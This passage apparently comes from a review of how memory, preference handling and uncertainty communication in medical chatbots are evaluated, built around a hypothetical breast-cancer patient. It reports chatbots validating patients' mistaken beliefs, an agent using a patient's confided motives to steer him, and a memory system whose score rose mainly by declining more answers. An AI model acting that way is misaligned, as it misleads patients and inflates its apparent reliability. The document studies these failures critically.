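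Zhang, Wang and colleagues also examined 150 wrong answers from the five older systems. In 108 of them, the retrieved material included health facts about someone other than the patient. In one case, a patient asked about her own symptoms and the system retrieved information about her father's medication. People often ask on behalf of relatives, so a memory that does not record who each fact is about will get worse the more a family uses it.

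Systems do worse with long histories even when the facts stay the same. The researchers repeated 105 early questions after each patient's full history had accumulated, and three of the five older systems lost between 10.5 and 11.5 points. MedGraph lost 5.7 points, which could be due to chance.

The benchmark contains errors. The researchers checked 40 MedGraph answers that had been marked wrong and attributed 15 of them to a faulty reference answer or a mistake by the automated grader. One question in the paper asks what a patient's current dose would be if he had cut his sertraline to 25 mg three months earlier. The reference answer is 50 mg, because the records contain no such cut. Four of the older systems answered 25 mg, which is defensible given the question's wording, at least in translation. MedGraph's true accuracy may therefore be well above 51.9%.

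Similarity search seems to be the wrong tool for measurements. On ESL-Bench, models that could query the readings with software answered between 45% and 63% of questions correctly, while a memory system that retrieves passages of text answered fewer than 38% correctly. No method correctly answered more than 31% of the questions about why a reading had changed.

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026 to answer the questions. Newer models may combine facts better than GPT-5.1, but they can't use a fact that the memory system fails to retrieve.

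### Knowing when the record is silent

A chatbot that replies "I have no record of your dose" may be right to abstain, or it may have lost the information. Tests of abstention often don't distinguish these cases. In MedLoCoMo, one question in three is unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would get a combined score of 33.3. Six of the 13 models scored lower.

Adding Mem0 to Gemma3-27B raised its combined score from 40.3 to 57.6, mainly because the model declined to answer more often. On questions about a single admission, the share of unanswerable questions it declined rose from 33.3% to 87.7%, while the share of answerable questions it got right rose only from 44.0% to 52.5%.

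*CUE-Mem* (2026), a general test of conversations that include images, shows the same confusion. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on questions it should refuse rose from 38.1% to 80.2% when the user had only hinted at the relevant facts. The researchers attribute this to systems missing the hints and refusing by default. An abstention rate is informative only alongside the share of answerable questions the same system gets right.

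Wang and colleagues looked at the opposite error by counting how often wrong answers were confident, though they wrote no unanswerable questions. Across 12 memory systems, 60% to 92% of wrong answers were confident. A patient cannot tell such an answer from a correct one unless she remembers the fact herself.

### Raising a fact the patient did not ask about

The published question closest to Ruth's comes from MedMemoryBench. A patient writes that his knee pain is back and asks whether he can take a painkiller again. During the preceding months of conversation, a doctor had told him to stop ibuprofen because, with two of his other medicines, it can damage the kidneys and raise potassium. MedGraph's profile contained the warning, and the reply told him not to take ibuprofen. Another system, LightMem, retrieved both his earlier use of the drug and the order to stop it, without indicating which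 was current, and the reply said he could take a single 200 mg dose. A third system had stored the warning but did not retrieve it.

Before each advice question, the instructions tell the model to consider the patient's "allergy history, medical history, medications, and personal preferences", so the test does not measure whether the model would do so unprompted. A chatbot in ordinary use may have no such instruction, or have it among hundreds of others. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a general test of whether models respect earlier constraints when a later request does not resemble them, criticises prompts that disclose the task because the scores then partly measure how well a model adapts to the prompt.

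Even with the reminder, results are poor. Wang and colleagues tested Letta, the memory system with the best average, on 87 safety questions from five of their patients. Letta always keeps a block of key facts in view, and it answered 60 of the questions correctly. It did worst on questions where the reply had to respect a constraint specific to the patient, answering 7 of 12 correctly.

Giving the model the relevant fact solves only part of the problem. In the experiments by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the safety fact a question depended on was missing from the model's material 49.4% of the time without the profile and 1.1% of the time with it, but accuracy on safety-related questions rose only from 56.0% to 60.4%. Some of the remaining errors are probably grading mistakes. In a sample of 60 replies to advice questions, the automated grader rejected 42% of those that human annotators had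 accepted, often because the advice was sound but did not cite the patient's history. That strictness is sometimes right for Ruth, because "Ask your oncologist before stopping" is sound advice but would leave her unaware of the interaction.

MediLongChat uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can use a part of the patient's history that the question doesn't mention. In the paper's example, a patient has a persistent headache, and the right option is breast cancer that has spread to the brain. That option names the earlier illness, so the model doesn't have to think of it. Four of the five models scored exactly 80% on these questions, and the fifth scored 83.75%. Without a comparison run in which the models saw no history, we can't tell how much of this came from memory.

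Li, Deng and colleagues do test recall without a cue, since about a third of their references to earlier information concern something the user does not mention that day. However, they report only one score per day, from 0 to 1, in which an automated grader combines recall, accuracy, response to dangerous readings, privacy and general helpfulness. Their own agent averaged 0.668, the best existing memory system 0.634 and an agent with no memory 0.510. The agent without memory scored about three quarters as high as their own agent, so most of the score must depend on things other than remembering, and the result for uncued recall cannot be separated from the rest.

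Vatanparvar and colleagues score unprompted use most directly, but their test does not involve memory. They give the agent access to the patient's medical record and check whether it goes beyond the request, for example by warning someone who takes an antidepressant like Ruth's about a cough medicine that can react with it. Agents commonly completed the request without checking it against the patient's medicines or other conditions, and the strongest models offered patient-specific advice several times more often than the mid-tier ones. But the researchers use such warnings to distinguish excellent agents from passing ones, and nearly all agents passed, so missing a drug interaction can have little effect on an agent's result. The record is also easier to use than a remark from months ago, because it lists the patient's medicines in one place.

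No medical benchmark described here separately scores what Ruth needs, which is for the chatbot to use a fact from an earlier conversation in its advice without a reminder. The design of Li, Du and colleagues could supply such a score. A tester would ask the chatbot which antidepressant Ruth takes, then whether paroxetine interacts with tamoxifen, and then, in a fresh session, about the hot flushes. If the chatbot passes the first two checks but fails the third, it remembers the drug and knows about the interaction but doesn't use them unprompted. The tester should repeat the exercise with a second patient who takes venlafaxine, which hardly affects the enzyme. A chatbot that warns both women is giving a standard caution without using either one's history.

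### What a chatbot should not keep or pass on

A system that stores everything and reveals it to anyone could score perfectly on every test of recall. But Ruth may not want her husband, who sometimes uses her tablet, to find out from a chatbot that she takes an antidepressant. Evaluations of memory therefore also need to test whether a system withholds information when it should.

Li, Deng and colleagues included memory in their test, scheduling 294 checks of four behaviours: keeping key medical information, leaving sensitive everyday details out of long-term memory, correcting a value that the user misreports, and giving third parties only what they are authorised to know. Requests from third parties and similar situations arise on 720 of the 1,800 simulated days. Correcting misreported values matters because a system that accepts every new statement as an update will replace a correct value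 with one the user has misremembered.

Their results do not show how any system did on these checks, because the four behaviours are combined into one daily score. Averaging is a poor way to score privacy, because an agent with better recall can gain enough points to offset telling a relative about a diagnosis, a trade the patient would not consider fair. Separate pass rates for storage and disclosure would show these failures. Evaluators also need to inspect the stored data itself, because a system can keep a sensitive detail for months without mentioning it in a reply.

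None of the medical memory tests covers deletion at the patient's request. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine privacy in depth or assess whether anyone can interpret or edit the stored memory. MedGraph never removes a safety fact, so an allergy that doctors later rule out stays in the profile, as does a warning about a drug the patient no longer takes. This is a cautious choice, but it could steer a patient away from a treatment that is safe for her.

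A deletion test could begin with Ruth asking the chatbot to forget her antidepressant. The tester would search the stored memory for the drug's name and for notes derived from it, since an entry such as "her depression medicine may weaken tamoxifen" would still reveal that she takes an antidepressant. In a later session, the tester would ask about the drug directly and through a related question. Before deleting anything, a good system would also tell Ruth that it will no longer be able to warn her about interactions with that drug.

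## Recognising and respecting what the patient prefers

Two women with the same tumour and the same medical history can want different things, and both can be right. So even with every fact about Ruth on record, a chatbot still needs information about what she values. Some of her wishes are about the treatment itself, such as whether to keep her breast. Others are about who decides. She may want to choose alone, choose with her surgeon, or leave the choice to someone else. Her wish to avoid survival figures is about how much she is told and when. These preferences vary independently, so a woman who wants to read every study may still want her surgeon to decide.

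### Why Ruth's choice of operation has no reference answer

In week 3, Ruth's surgeon offers her breast-conserving surgery with radiotherapy, or mastectomy, which removes the whole breast. Randomised trials that followed women with early breast cancer for twenty years found that survival was the same after either operation. After breast-conserving surgery, the cancer comes back in the breast somewhat more often, and radiotherapy can mean daily hospital trips for weeks. A woman with a tumour like Ruth's usually doesn't need radiotherapy after a mastectomy, but it is a bigger operation and she loses the breast.

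A static benchmark would have to score either breast-conserving surgery or mastectomy as the correct answer. If it were conserving surgery, a reply that recommended mastectomy would lose marks even when the patient lives three hours from the nearest radiotherapy centre and wants to be finished with treatment. Scoring mastectomy as correct would be just as unfair to other patients.

Specialists may not agree on the right answer. Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, asked three specialists to recommend treatment in ten cases of childhood arthritis. No two of them agreed on more than one case. The researchers caution that such figures cannot separate reasonable differences from mistakes, but a benchmark that used any one specialist's recommendations as its reference would have marked each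 of the other two wrong in at least nine of the ten cases.

### How medicine measures shared decisions

In *shared decision-making*, the clinician contributes the evidence, the patient contributes what matters to her, and they decide together. Glyn Elwyn of Dartmouth College and his colleagues describe it in a three-step model. In *team talk*, the surgeon tells Ruth that she has a choice and offers to help her make it. In *option talk*, the surgeon compares the two operations. In *decision talk*, they work out which one fits her preferences.

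Elwyn's group also developed Observer OPTION-5, a scale that trained observers use to score recorded consultations. It has five items: whether the clinician makes clear that there is a choice, offers support, explains the options, asks what the patient prefers, and builds her answer into the decision. Observers score each item from 0 (no effort) to 4 (exemplary effort) and multiply the sum by five to get a total out of 100. A surgeon who explains both operations perfectly but never asks Ruth what she wants might score 4, 2, 4, 0 and 0, a total of 50.

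Ordinary consultations score much lower. A systematic review, *To what extent do general practitioners involve patients in decision-making?*, found a median score of 16 out of 100 across 21 studies of doctors without special training, which a chatbot could exceed just by listing the options.

OPTION-5 barely covers Ruth's other two kinds of preference. The older OPTION-12 scale has one item on how the patient likes to receive information and another on how involved she wants to be, but clinicians may not ask about these preferences. In *Communication competences of multiple sclerosis neurologists during advance care planning conversations*, none of the neurologists asked how patients liked to receive information, partly because their conversations followed a booklet.

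Other measures rely on the patient's own answers. *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder* describes the Decisional Conflict Scale, which has 16 items on whether she feels informed, clear about her values, supported, certain and satisfied with the choice. Scores range from 0 to 100. A score below 25 suggests that she is ready to act, and one above 37.5 suggests doubt or delay. A low score can mislead, because a woman who never heard about an alternative operation won't feel torn between the two.

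Observers and patients also judge the same consultation differently. In *Shared Decision-Making (SDM) for Female SUI*, a study of care for urinary incontinence in three countries, consultations that observers scored ten points higher on OPTION-5 scored 4.8 points higher on the doctors' ratings but only 0.7 points higher on the patients' own questionnaire, a difference that chance could explain.

### Applying the measures to language models

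Few studies from 2025 and 2026 apply these measures to language models, and two of the most detailed use the model to score human clinicians. *Automating the Observer OPTION-5 measure of shared decision making* (Selvaraj, Yen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 287 consultations in which surgeons discussed Ruth's choice with women who had early breast cancer. When GPT-4o had only a definition of each item and scored the items one at a time, its scores correlated only weakly with those of human raters (0.22). Adding detailed descriptions and scored examples raised the correlation to 0.45. In the final test, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached about 0.6, compared with 0.77 between two human raters. The researchers counted a total of 50 or more as high performance, so the surgeon who never asked Ruth what she wanted would have counted as a high performer.

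In *AI-Simulated Patients for Training Shared Decision-Making* (Herschbach, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026), medical students and physicians chatted with a simulated patient, such as a man with prostate cancer who "just wants the thing out". GPT-5 scored 61 chats with OPTION-12. Its totals agreed well with a human expert's (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) but were systematically higher. The clinicians scored lowest on asking how the patient prefers to receive information. Neither study put a chatbot in the clinician's place, although the second design would allow it.

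The best evidence on decisional conflict comes from a randomised trial, *Chatbot Use by Patients Seeking Urogynecologic Consultation* (Wood, O'Sullivan and Tunitsky-Bitton, 2026). It assigned 125 patients with conditions such as prolapse or incontinence to use ChatGPT-4o before their first visit, after it, or not at all. Decisional conflict did not differ between the groups immediately or three months later. It was low in all of them, so the chatbot had little room to reduce it.

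Scores had more room to improve in a pilot trial of a chatbot that explains genetic testing for hereditary cancer. In *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education*, the average was 33 with the chatbot and 53 with usual care, but the paper describes the trial as exploratory and too small for firm conclusions. Even decision aids designed for Ruth's situation have had modest effects. *Patient decision aids in breast surgery and breast reconstruction reduce decisional conflict* pooled eight studies and found a difference of 3.08 points, which was not statistically significant despite the paper's title.

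None of these measures shows whether a model's recommendation changes with the patient's wishes. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Each model read two case summaries, once with no stated preference as a control and once with each of 12 patient preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. This made 104 trials. The models rated how aggressive their own recommendations were, from 1 to 5.

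All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. Asking GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before recommending anything did not increase the shift. Before the patient had expressed any preference, GPT-5.2 started at 3.5 and Claude and Gemini at 2.0, so a patient who says nothing about her values may get more or less aggressive advice depending on which chatbot she uses.

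Basu treats the small shifts as a failure, but some may have been appropriate. One case was a patient with chest discomfort, which most doctors would investigate whatever the patient preferred. The scale also limits movement, since a model that starts at 2 can drop only one point for a patient who wants gentler treatment. With two cases, one run per condition and no clinicians checking the ratings, the study is a pilot. Its most useful lesson is that acknowledging a preference is too easy to count as respecting it. In the arthritis study, the specialists likewise rated the decision aid acceptable 97% of the time for acknowledging the patient's input, but 70% of the time for the appropriateness of the treatment.

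Practical preferences are easier to score. In their test of health agents, Vatanparvar and colleagues check whether the agent respects which specialist, type of visit and time the patient prefers. If the patient's choice is unavailable, the agent should explain why and offer alternatives instead of silently substituting one.

### Telling a preference from pressure

A test that rewarded only large shifts would favour a model that gives way to everything. Ruth is the authority on whether she dreads radiotherapy, but she can be wrong about what it does. The model has reason to change its recommendation because of her dread, but only its explanation because of a mistaken belief, no matter how often she repeats the belief or who else shares it.

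Patients often express a preference and a factual belief in the same sentence. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with questions about the same cancer treatments, worded either to fit the evidence or to contradict it. Unsafe replies rose from 5.1% to 14.4% when the wording contradicted the evidence. In one dialogue, the user concludes that she shouldn't have a mastectomy because it is dangerous. Declining a mastectomy could be a good choice, although her reason is wrong. The best reply would support the choice and correct the reason, but an overall safety rating cannot show whether a model did both.

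*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) argues that evaluators need to establish whether each user's claim is true before measuring sycophancy, because agreeing with a correct claim is helpful. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) warns that efforts to reduce sycophancy could make models less responsive to context in general. A test of preferences therefore has to count good changes of advice as well as bad ones, as the two-turn version of stick-or-switch does.

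Such a test could start with one message describing Ruth's tumour and asking which operation would suit her better, then add a different sentence in each version.

| What Ruth adds | Type of statement | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I know survival is the same, but the radiotherapy centre is three hours away and I want this over with." | Preference | Leans towards mastectomy and explains that her wishes are the reason |
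| "My sister says women who keep the breast die sooner, so it has to come off." | Mistaken claim | Corrects the claim and asks what she would want, given that survival is the same |
| "I had radiotherapy to my chest for lymphoma when I was 19." | Relevant fact | Leans towards mastectomy, because more radiation to the same area may be unsafe, and tells her to make sure the surgeon knows |

All three sentences point towards mastectomy. A model that always agrees with the patient will recommend it each time and fail only on the sister's claim, while a model that never changes its advice will pass only on that claim. The evaluator should therefore report how often a model passes all three versions, since an average would hide the difference between these two faults.

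Another message from Ruth would make the test harder. If she says she understands the model's correction but still wants the breast removed, she is expressing a preference, and the model should help her act on it. If she only insists that her sister must be right, the model should keep to the facts.

When Ruth has a fever during chemotherapy, staying at home isn't safe, even if she prefers it. She can refuse to go to hospital, but the chatbot should still tell her to go that night and ask what is stopping her, because it may be able to help, for example with transport.

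### When the preference changes between sessions

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) followed people's answers over five rounds of advance care planning, in which people decide what care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. Their tolerance of pain stayed mostly stable, but their concern about cost fluctuated more, especially after they had considered scenarios about money or dependence on others.

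General tests of personalisation have started to cover such changes, though not in medicine. *HorizonBench* (2026) includes events that imply a new preference before the user states it. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference the same and changes the situation, so that the model should apply the preference in one case but not in the other.

For Ruth, the test could open with her week 1 session, in which she says she wants no survival figures. In the year 2 session, she asks either whether her back pain could be cancer or, in a second version, how likely it is that the cancer has come back. In the first version, the chatbot should take the question seriously and tell her which symptoms need urgent care, without volunteering survival figures. It may fail to do this if it has lost track of her earlier wish. In the second version, it should answer her question about likelihood, and it will fail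 if it treats that wish as a permanent rule.

In year 2, Ruth asks about her chance of recurrence, but she may still not want to know her chance of dying. A good chatbot would answer her question and check what else she wants to know before going further. The evaluator should give credit for checking, because neither her earlier wish nor her new request settles whether she wants to know her chance of dying.

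### How much to say at once

Most people never state a preference about the length or tone of a reply. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) surveyed 191 American caregivers of children. The researchers had GPT-4o answer 40 questions about childhood infections in each of four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver rated six replies, for a total of 1,146 ratings.

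The caregivers' satisfaction depended most on how useful a reply was. Covering more topics made no significant difference to satisfaction once the researchers accounted for the other qualities. Among 415 negative comments, 120 complained that a reply was too long and 116 that it lacked detail. These complaints are compatible, because people who wanted more detail often wanted something specific, such as the next step, a credible source or the reason for a recommendation.

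Some caregivers suggested a short answer first, with more on request. One wrote, "It's not like the user only gets one chance to ask a question". Huang and colleagues do not report how many felt this way, and the participants read fixed texts, so the survey didn't test whether such a conversation would work better. Rubrics that reward completeness in a single reply would penalise a chatbot that answers briefly and offers to explain more. A multi-turn evaluation could instead score what the patient has learned by the end, while still requiring urgent warnings in the first reply, since some people won't ask for more.

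The caregivers also disagreed about warmth. In their comments, 118 praised an appropriate tone, 77 found a reply too cold and 37 found one too empathetic. Eighteen participants rejected any expression of empathy from an AI, and some said it made them trust the information less. An average warmth score hides this disagreement. It would be more informative to give simulated patients different preferences and score how well the chatbot adapts to each.

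### Using what the patient cares about

A chatbot can also use a patient's motives to encourage her. Polaris, a voice system made by the company Hippocratic AI, phones patients and stores their personal goals from one call for use in the next. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well models work such memories into a conversation. Polaris scored 92%, OpenAI's o1 64%, the best open model 57% and GPT-4o 52%.

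The company assessed its own product, Polaris, on a benchmark it had created, after training Polaris in the skill being tested. It used simulated calls and a language model as judge. The competing models were also old by 2026. The result shows that the training taught Polaris to use memories the way the company wants, but not whether patients want this too.

The paper describes a man who dislikes his blood pressure cuff and has said he hopes to live to see his daughter's wedding. The company rejects a reply in which the agent reminds him of the wedding and tells him regular measurement is essential to reaching it. It prefers a reply in which the agent sympathises about the cuff, mentions his wish to be there for his family, and asks how he sees the trade-off. Mukherjee and colleagues consider the first reply pushy and the second motivational.

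A reply's tone, however, is a poor guide to whether it is manipulative. The pushy reply at least makes clear which of the patient's remarks the agent is using, so he can object. The gentler reply uses the same remark less openly, and he may not notice. It matters more whether the motive the agent appeals to is relevant to the decision and whether the patient can refuse. Measuring his blood pressure could plausibly help him reach the wedding, although "essential" is an overstatement.

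Suppose Ruth has told the chatbot that she wants to see her daughter graduate. If she later struggles to keep taking tamoxifen, reminding her of this supports a decision she has already made, and the drug lowers her risk of recurrence. Using the graduation to steer her towards mastectomy would be manipulative, because mastectomy gives her no better chance of being there than the other operation. An evaluator could run both scenarios with the same stored remark, and a good system would bring up the graduation only in the first.

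Human clinicians steer patients too. *Decision Making about Localized Esophageal Cancer Treatment* found that clinicians regularly implied their recommendations and preferences. OPTION-5 might not reveal this, because none of its five items deducts points for steering. Chatbots need a separate check for influence because they can store what a patient confides and use it in every later conversation. Polaris also books appointments, so a test should include a call in which a booking would benefit the clinic more than the patient. The test should count how often the agent returns to the patient's personal motives after the patient has said no.

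## Communicating uncertainty and revising it as the illness develops

In year 2, Ruth asks how likely it is that her cancer has come back, and this time she wants a figure. A chatbot that gives her one has to base it on evidence, put it in a form she understands, and update it when she reports something new. A reply that sounds careful can still fail at any of these tasks.

### Why nobody can answer "will it come back?"

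*Navigating the uncertainty* summarises Han, Klein and Arora's (2011) taxonomy of uncertainty in health care, which has three sources: probability (the outcome is a matter of chance), ambiguity (the evidence is weak, missing or conflicting) and complexity (so many factors interact that even good evidence is hard to apply). A chatbot adds two more, because the model may lack medical knowledge that people have or facts about the patient.

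The table splits one reply to Ruth's question into parts. The figure in it is invented.

| Source of uncertainty | Words for Ruth | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | "Of 100 women with a cancer and treatment like yours, about 12 have it come back within ten years and 88 do not. Nobody can tell which group you will be in." | Only time |
| Weak or conflicting evidence | "Studies disagree on whether taking paroxetine with tamoxifen raises the risk." | Better studies |
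| Complexity | "Your risk depends on the tumour, the chemotherapy and how regularly you take tamoxifen, so this figure is a rough guide." | A clinician's estimate from her own details |
| The model's lack of knowledge | "I am not sure how your gene test changes the figure. Your oncologist can tell you." | A reliable source |
| Missing facts about Ruth | "Is your back pain new? Are your legs weak or numb?" | Ruth's answer |

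The message to Ruth should open with the questions in the last row, because weak legs would mean going to hospital that night. If the chatbot replaced all five rows with "I can't be certain", she would not know whether to wait, ring her oncologist or supply a missing fact.

Clinicians also tend to express uncertainty about chance more than other kinds. *Communicating uncertainties when disclosing diagnostic test results for (Alzheimer's) dementia* applied the taxonomy to consultations in memory clinics. About half of the clinicians' expressions of uncertainty concerned chance, such as one clinician's remark that "nobody knows" how fast a patient will decline.

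*Navigating the uncertainty* also describes work by Pomare and colleagues, who checked the taxonomy against 94 articles. They concluded that the kinds of uncertainty overlap, and added uncertainty about ethics and about the health system, such as which clinic Ruth should ring about her back. A grader should therefore check that the reply gives Ruth the right next step for each doubt, and not require every sentence to fit one category.

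### Whether stated risks come true

A source is *calibrated* if the things it calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The *Brier score* measures how far individual forecasts are from what happened:

$$B = \frac{(p_1 - o_1)^2 + (p_2 - o_2)^2 + \cdots + (p_N - o_N)^2}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. In this invented example, three chatbots estimate the risk of recurrence for the same five women.

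| Woman | Did the cancer return? | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | No | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | No | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | No | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Yes | 20% | 60% | 95% |
| Brier score | | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Chatbot A is calibrated, since one in five women had a recurrence, but its figure does not distinguish the woman who had one from the other four. Chatbot C ranks her highest, as B does, but scores worse than A because it gave the other four an even chance of recurrence. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) explains why researchers need to measure both calibration and ranking: ranking scores stay the same when every probability is stretched in the same direction, so they cannot reveal Chatbot C's fault. A real test would need hundreds of patients, and for Ruth's question it would take ten years.

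Most researchers avoid the wait by asking models how confident they are in their exam answers. That confidence is an estimate of the chance that the answer is right, which is different from the risk the answer describes. For example, a model could be sure, and correct, that a risk is 12%.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) asked five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had them state their confidence. The study then replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and counted how often the models chose it. The table gives the results in percent.

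| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | Wrong with high confidence | Abstains when the right answer is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 80.9 | 3.4 | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 90.9 | 18.0 | 38.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.6 | 90.1 | 24.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0 | 90.8 | 22.2 | 15.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8 | 98.7 | 49.8 | 23.8 |

GPT-5 is the only model tested whose confidence roughly matches its accuracy. Its low abstention rate is partly due to the test's design. Removing the right option removes no information from the question, so a model that can identify the missing answer has reason to reject "insufficient information" as false. The "none of the above" option in the stick-or-switch test is fairer. GPT-5's average confidence dropped to 69.1% when the answer was missing, and its share of wrong answers with high confidence was 18.6%, against 42.8% for GPT-4o.

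Tahermazandarani and colleagues also added warnings to the questions, such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete". The models' stated confidence barely changed, which the researchers regard as a failure. But the questions were as complete as before, so keeping the same confidence may have been correct.

Lowering a model's confidence in all its answers can improve calibration without showing which answers to doubt. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), a test on Spanish medical exams, MedGemma was about five points less confident than the general model it derives from, but no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

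A model's confidence should also depend on how much the patient has revealed. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each turn, since a good average can hide an overconfident first reply. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave models 583 cases in stages, from 1% of the patient's information to all of it, and compared 27 ways of estimating confidence. No type of method worked well on all three of their datasets. Their own method lists the symptoms expected for the proposed diagnosis and checks which ones the patient has confirmed, contradicted or not mentioned. On one dataset, the correlation between its estimates and accuracy was on average 0.41 higher than for the 27 others. The method also identifies what to ask about next, since it shows which expected symptoms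 the patient hasn't mentioned.

### Whether patients grasp the size of a risk

An accurate risk estimate does little good if the patient misunderstands it. European drug leaflets use "common" for side effects that affect 1 to 10 in 100 people, and "rare" for those that affect 1 to 10 in 10,000. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies of how laypeople understand such words. On average, people took "common" to mean 59% and "rare" to mean 10%. Individual estimates for "rare" ranged from 0% to 80%.

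Patients overestimate the risk of side effects less when they see numbers instead of words. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* describes a study of 120 patients taking statins, who estimated the risk of a "common" side effect at 34.2%, and at 8.1% when they saw the numerical equivalent. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, found the same tendency across ten randomised trials. If Ruth is wondering whether to stop tamoxifen, a chatbot that copies "common" from the leaflet could make the side effects seem several times more likely than they are.

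The evidence on which number formats to use is weaker. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 99 articles and judged most of the evidence weak or insufficient. Some studies found that people remembered percentages better than counts such as "12 in 100", while others found the reverse or no difference. There is stronger evidence that people find numbers with the same denominator, such as "3 in 100" and "12 in 100", easier to work with than numbers with different denominators, such as "1 in 33" and "1 in 8". One large study found that people remembered a percentage less well with each added decimal place.

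In 10 of the 12 samples in the review by Andreadis and colleagues, most people preferred numbers, alone or with words. Ancker, Benda and colleagues consider the evidence on preferences weak in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*. Ruth's preference changed within two years, so the chatbot can ask her what she prefers.

A risk figure also needs a time frame, because a risk of 12 in 100 within ten years is very different from the same risk within one year. Materials by human experts often omit it. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 decision aids and found that 68 gave a time frame and 49 had at least one section that described risks only in words. A rubric that required a time frame would hold chatbots to a higher standard than many published aids meet.

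Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how nine models turn numbers into words. Each model saw 100 simulated estimates of a risk, such as the risk of cancer, and chose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and another phrase for how certain the estimate was. Likelihood and certainty can differ, since a 10% risk estimated from 950 patients is more certain than the same risk estimated from 50. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when models use stronger phrases for larger numbers and use the whole range of phrases.

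GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood but 0.37 on certainty, where no model exceeded 0.40. The models' answers were mostly "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" whatever the data. The low score is partly due to the choice of measure, because GPT-5.4's result rose to 0.57 when the researchers scored certainty by the spread of the estimates. The scoring also penalises models for avoiding extreme phrases, though avoiding them may be sensible in medicine. But if a chatbot calls every estimate "somewhat certain", Ruth can't tell which estimates are well supported and which are guesses.

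GPT-5.4's phrases for likelihood also closely matched scales that experts use, but patients may not understand them as intended. Laypeople interpret "unlikely" as about 18% on average, with individual interpretations ranging from 0 to 85%, so a test of wording has to ask people what probability they understood.

### Revising a risk when something changes

Suppose that before her back began to hurt, the chance that Ruth's cancer had already returned was 2%. (The 12 in 100 above covers the next ten years, so it is a different risk.) Suppose also that such pain is five times as common in women with a recurrence as in women without one. Both numbers are invented. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new risk, and a group of 1,000 women like Ruth makes it easier to follow:

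1. Of the 1,000 women, 20 have a recurrence and 980 do not.
2. If half of the 20 have the pain, that makes 10 women. The pain is a fifth as common among the others, so 10% of the 980 have it, or 98 women.
3. Altogether 108 women have the pain, and 10 of them have a recurrence, which is about 9%.

Ancker and colleagues reserve the term *natural frequencies* for counts like these, which follow one group of people through each step. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a randomised crossover trial with 329 participants, people found a test's statistics easier to understand as natural frequencies than as odds and likelihood ratios (median ratings of 19 and −15). They also judged the test more accurate when they saw odds and likelihood ratios, so the format can change how good a test seems. People can still get the sums wrong in an easier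 format, so the chatbot should do the arithmetic and show Ruth the counts.

Ruth then has a scan, which comes back clear. If the scan misses one recurrence in ten and is clear for 95% of women without a recurrence, it would be clear for 1 of the 10 women with a recurrence and about 93 of the other 98. Her risk falls to 1 in 94, or about 1%. A longitudinal test could present these events in three sessions.

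| Session | What Ruth reports | Chance that the cancer has returned | What the chatbot should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | No symptoms | 2% | The figure comes from women with similar cancers |
| Second | New back pain | 9% | A recurrence makes this pain more likely, but 91 in 100 women in her position do not have one |
| Third | A clear scan | 1% | The scan finds most recurrences, though not all |

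The tester should score the size of the change as well as the final figure. If a chatbot starts at 3% and applies the same factor of five to the odds, it should arrive at about 13%, and marking it wrong for missing 9% would penalise it twice for its starting figure. *BASIL* (2025) separates the starting figure from the update by asking a model for its own starting probability and its estimates of how strong the evidence is, then checking whether its revised probability follows from them.

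The chatbot's explanation for a changed figure needs a separate score. Ruth should know whether something new has happened or the chatbot is correcting a mistake, because if it is correcting a mistake, she may have already acted on bad advice. For chatbots that give no numbers, *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) scores revision from 1 to 5. A model that recognises new evidence as relevant but changes its assessment far too much gets a 2. The item is "not applicable" when all the case information is given at once, so a static benchmark cannot test it.

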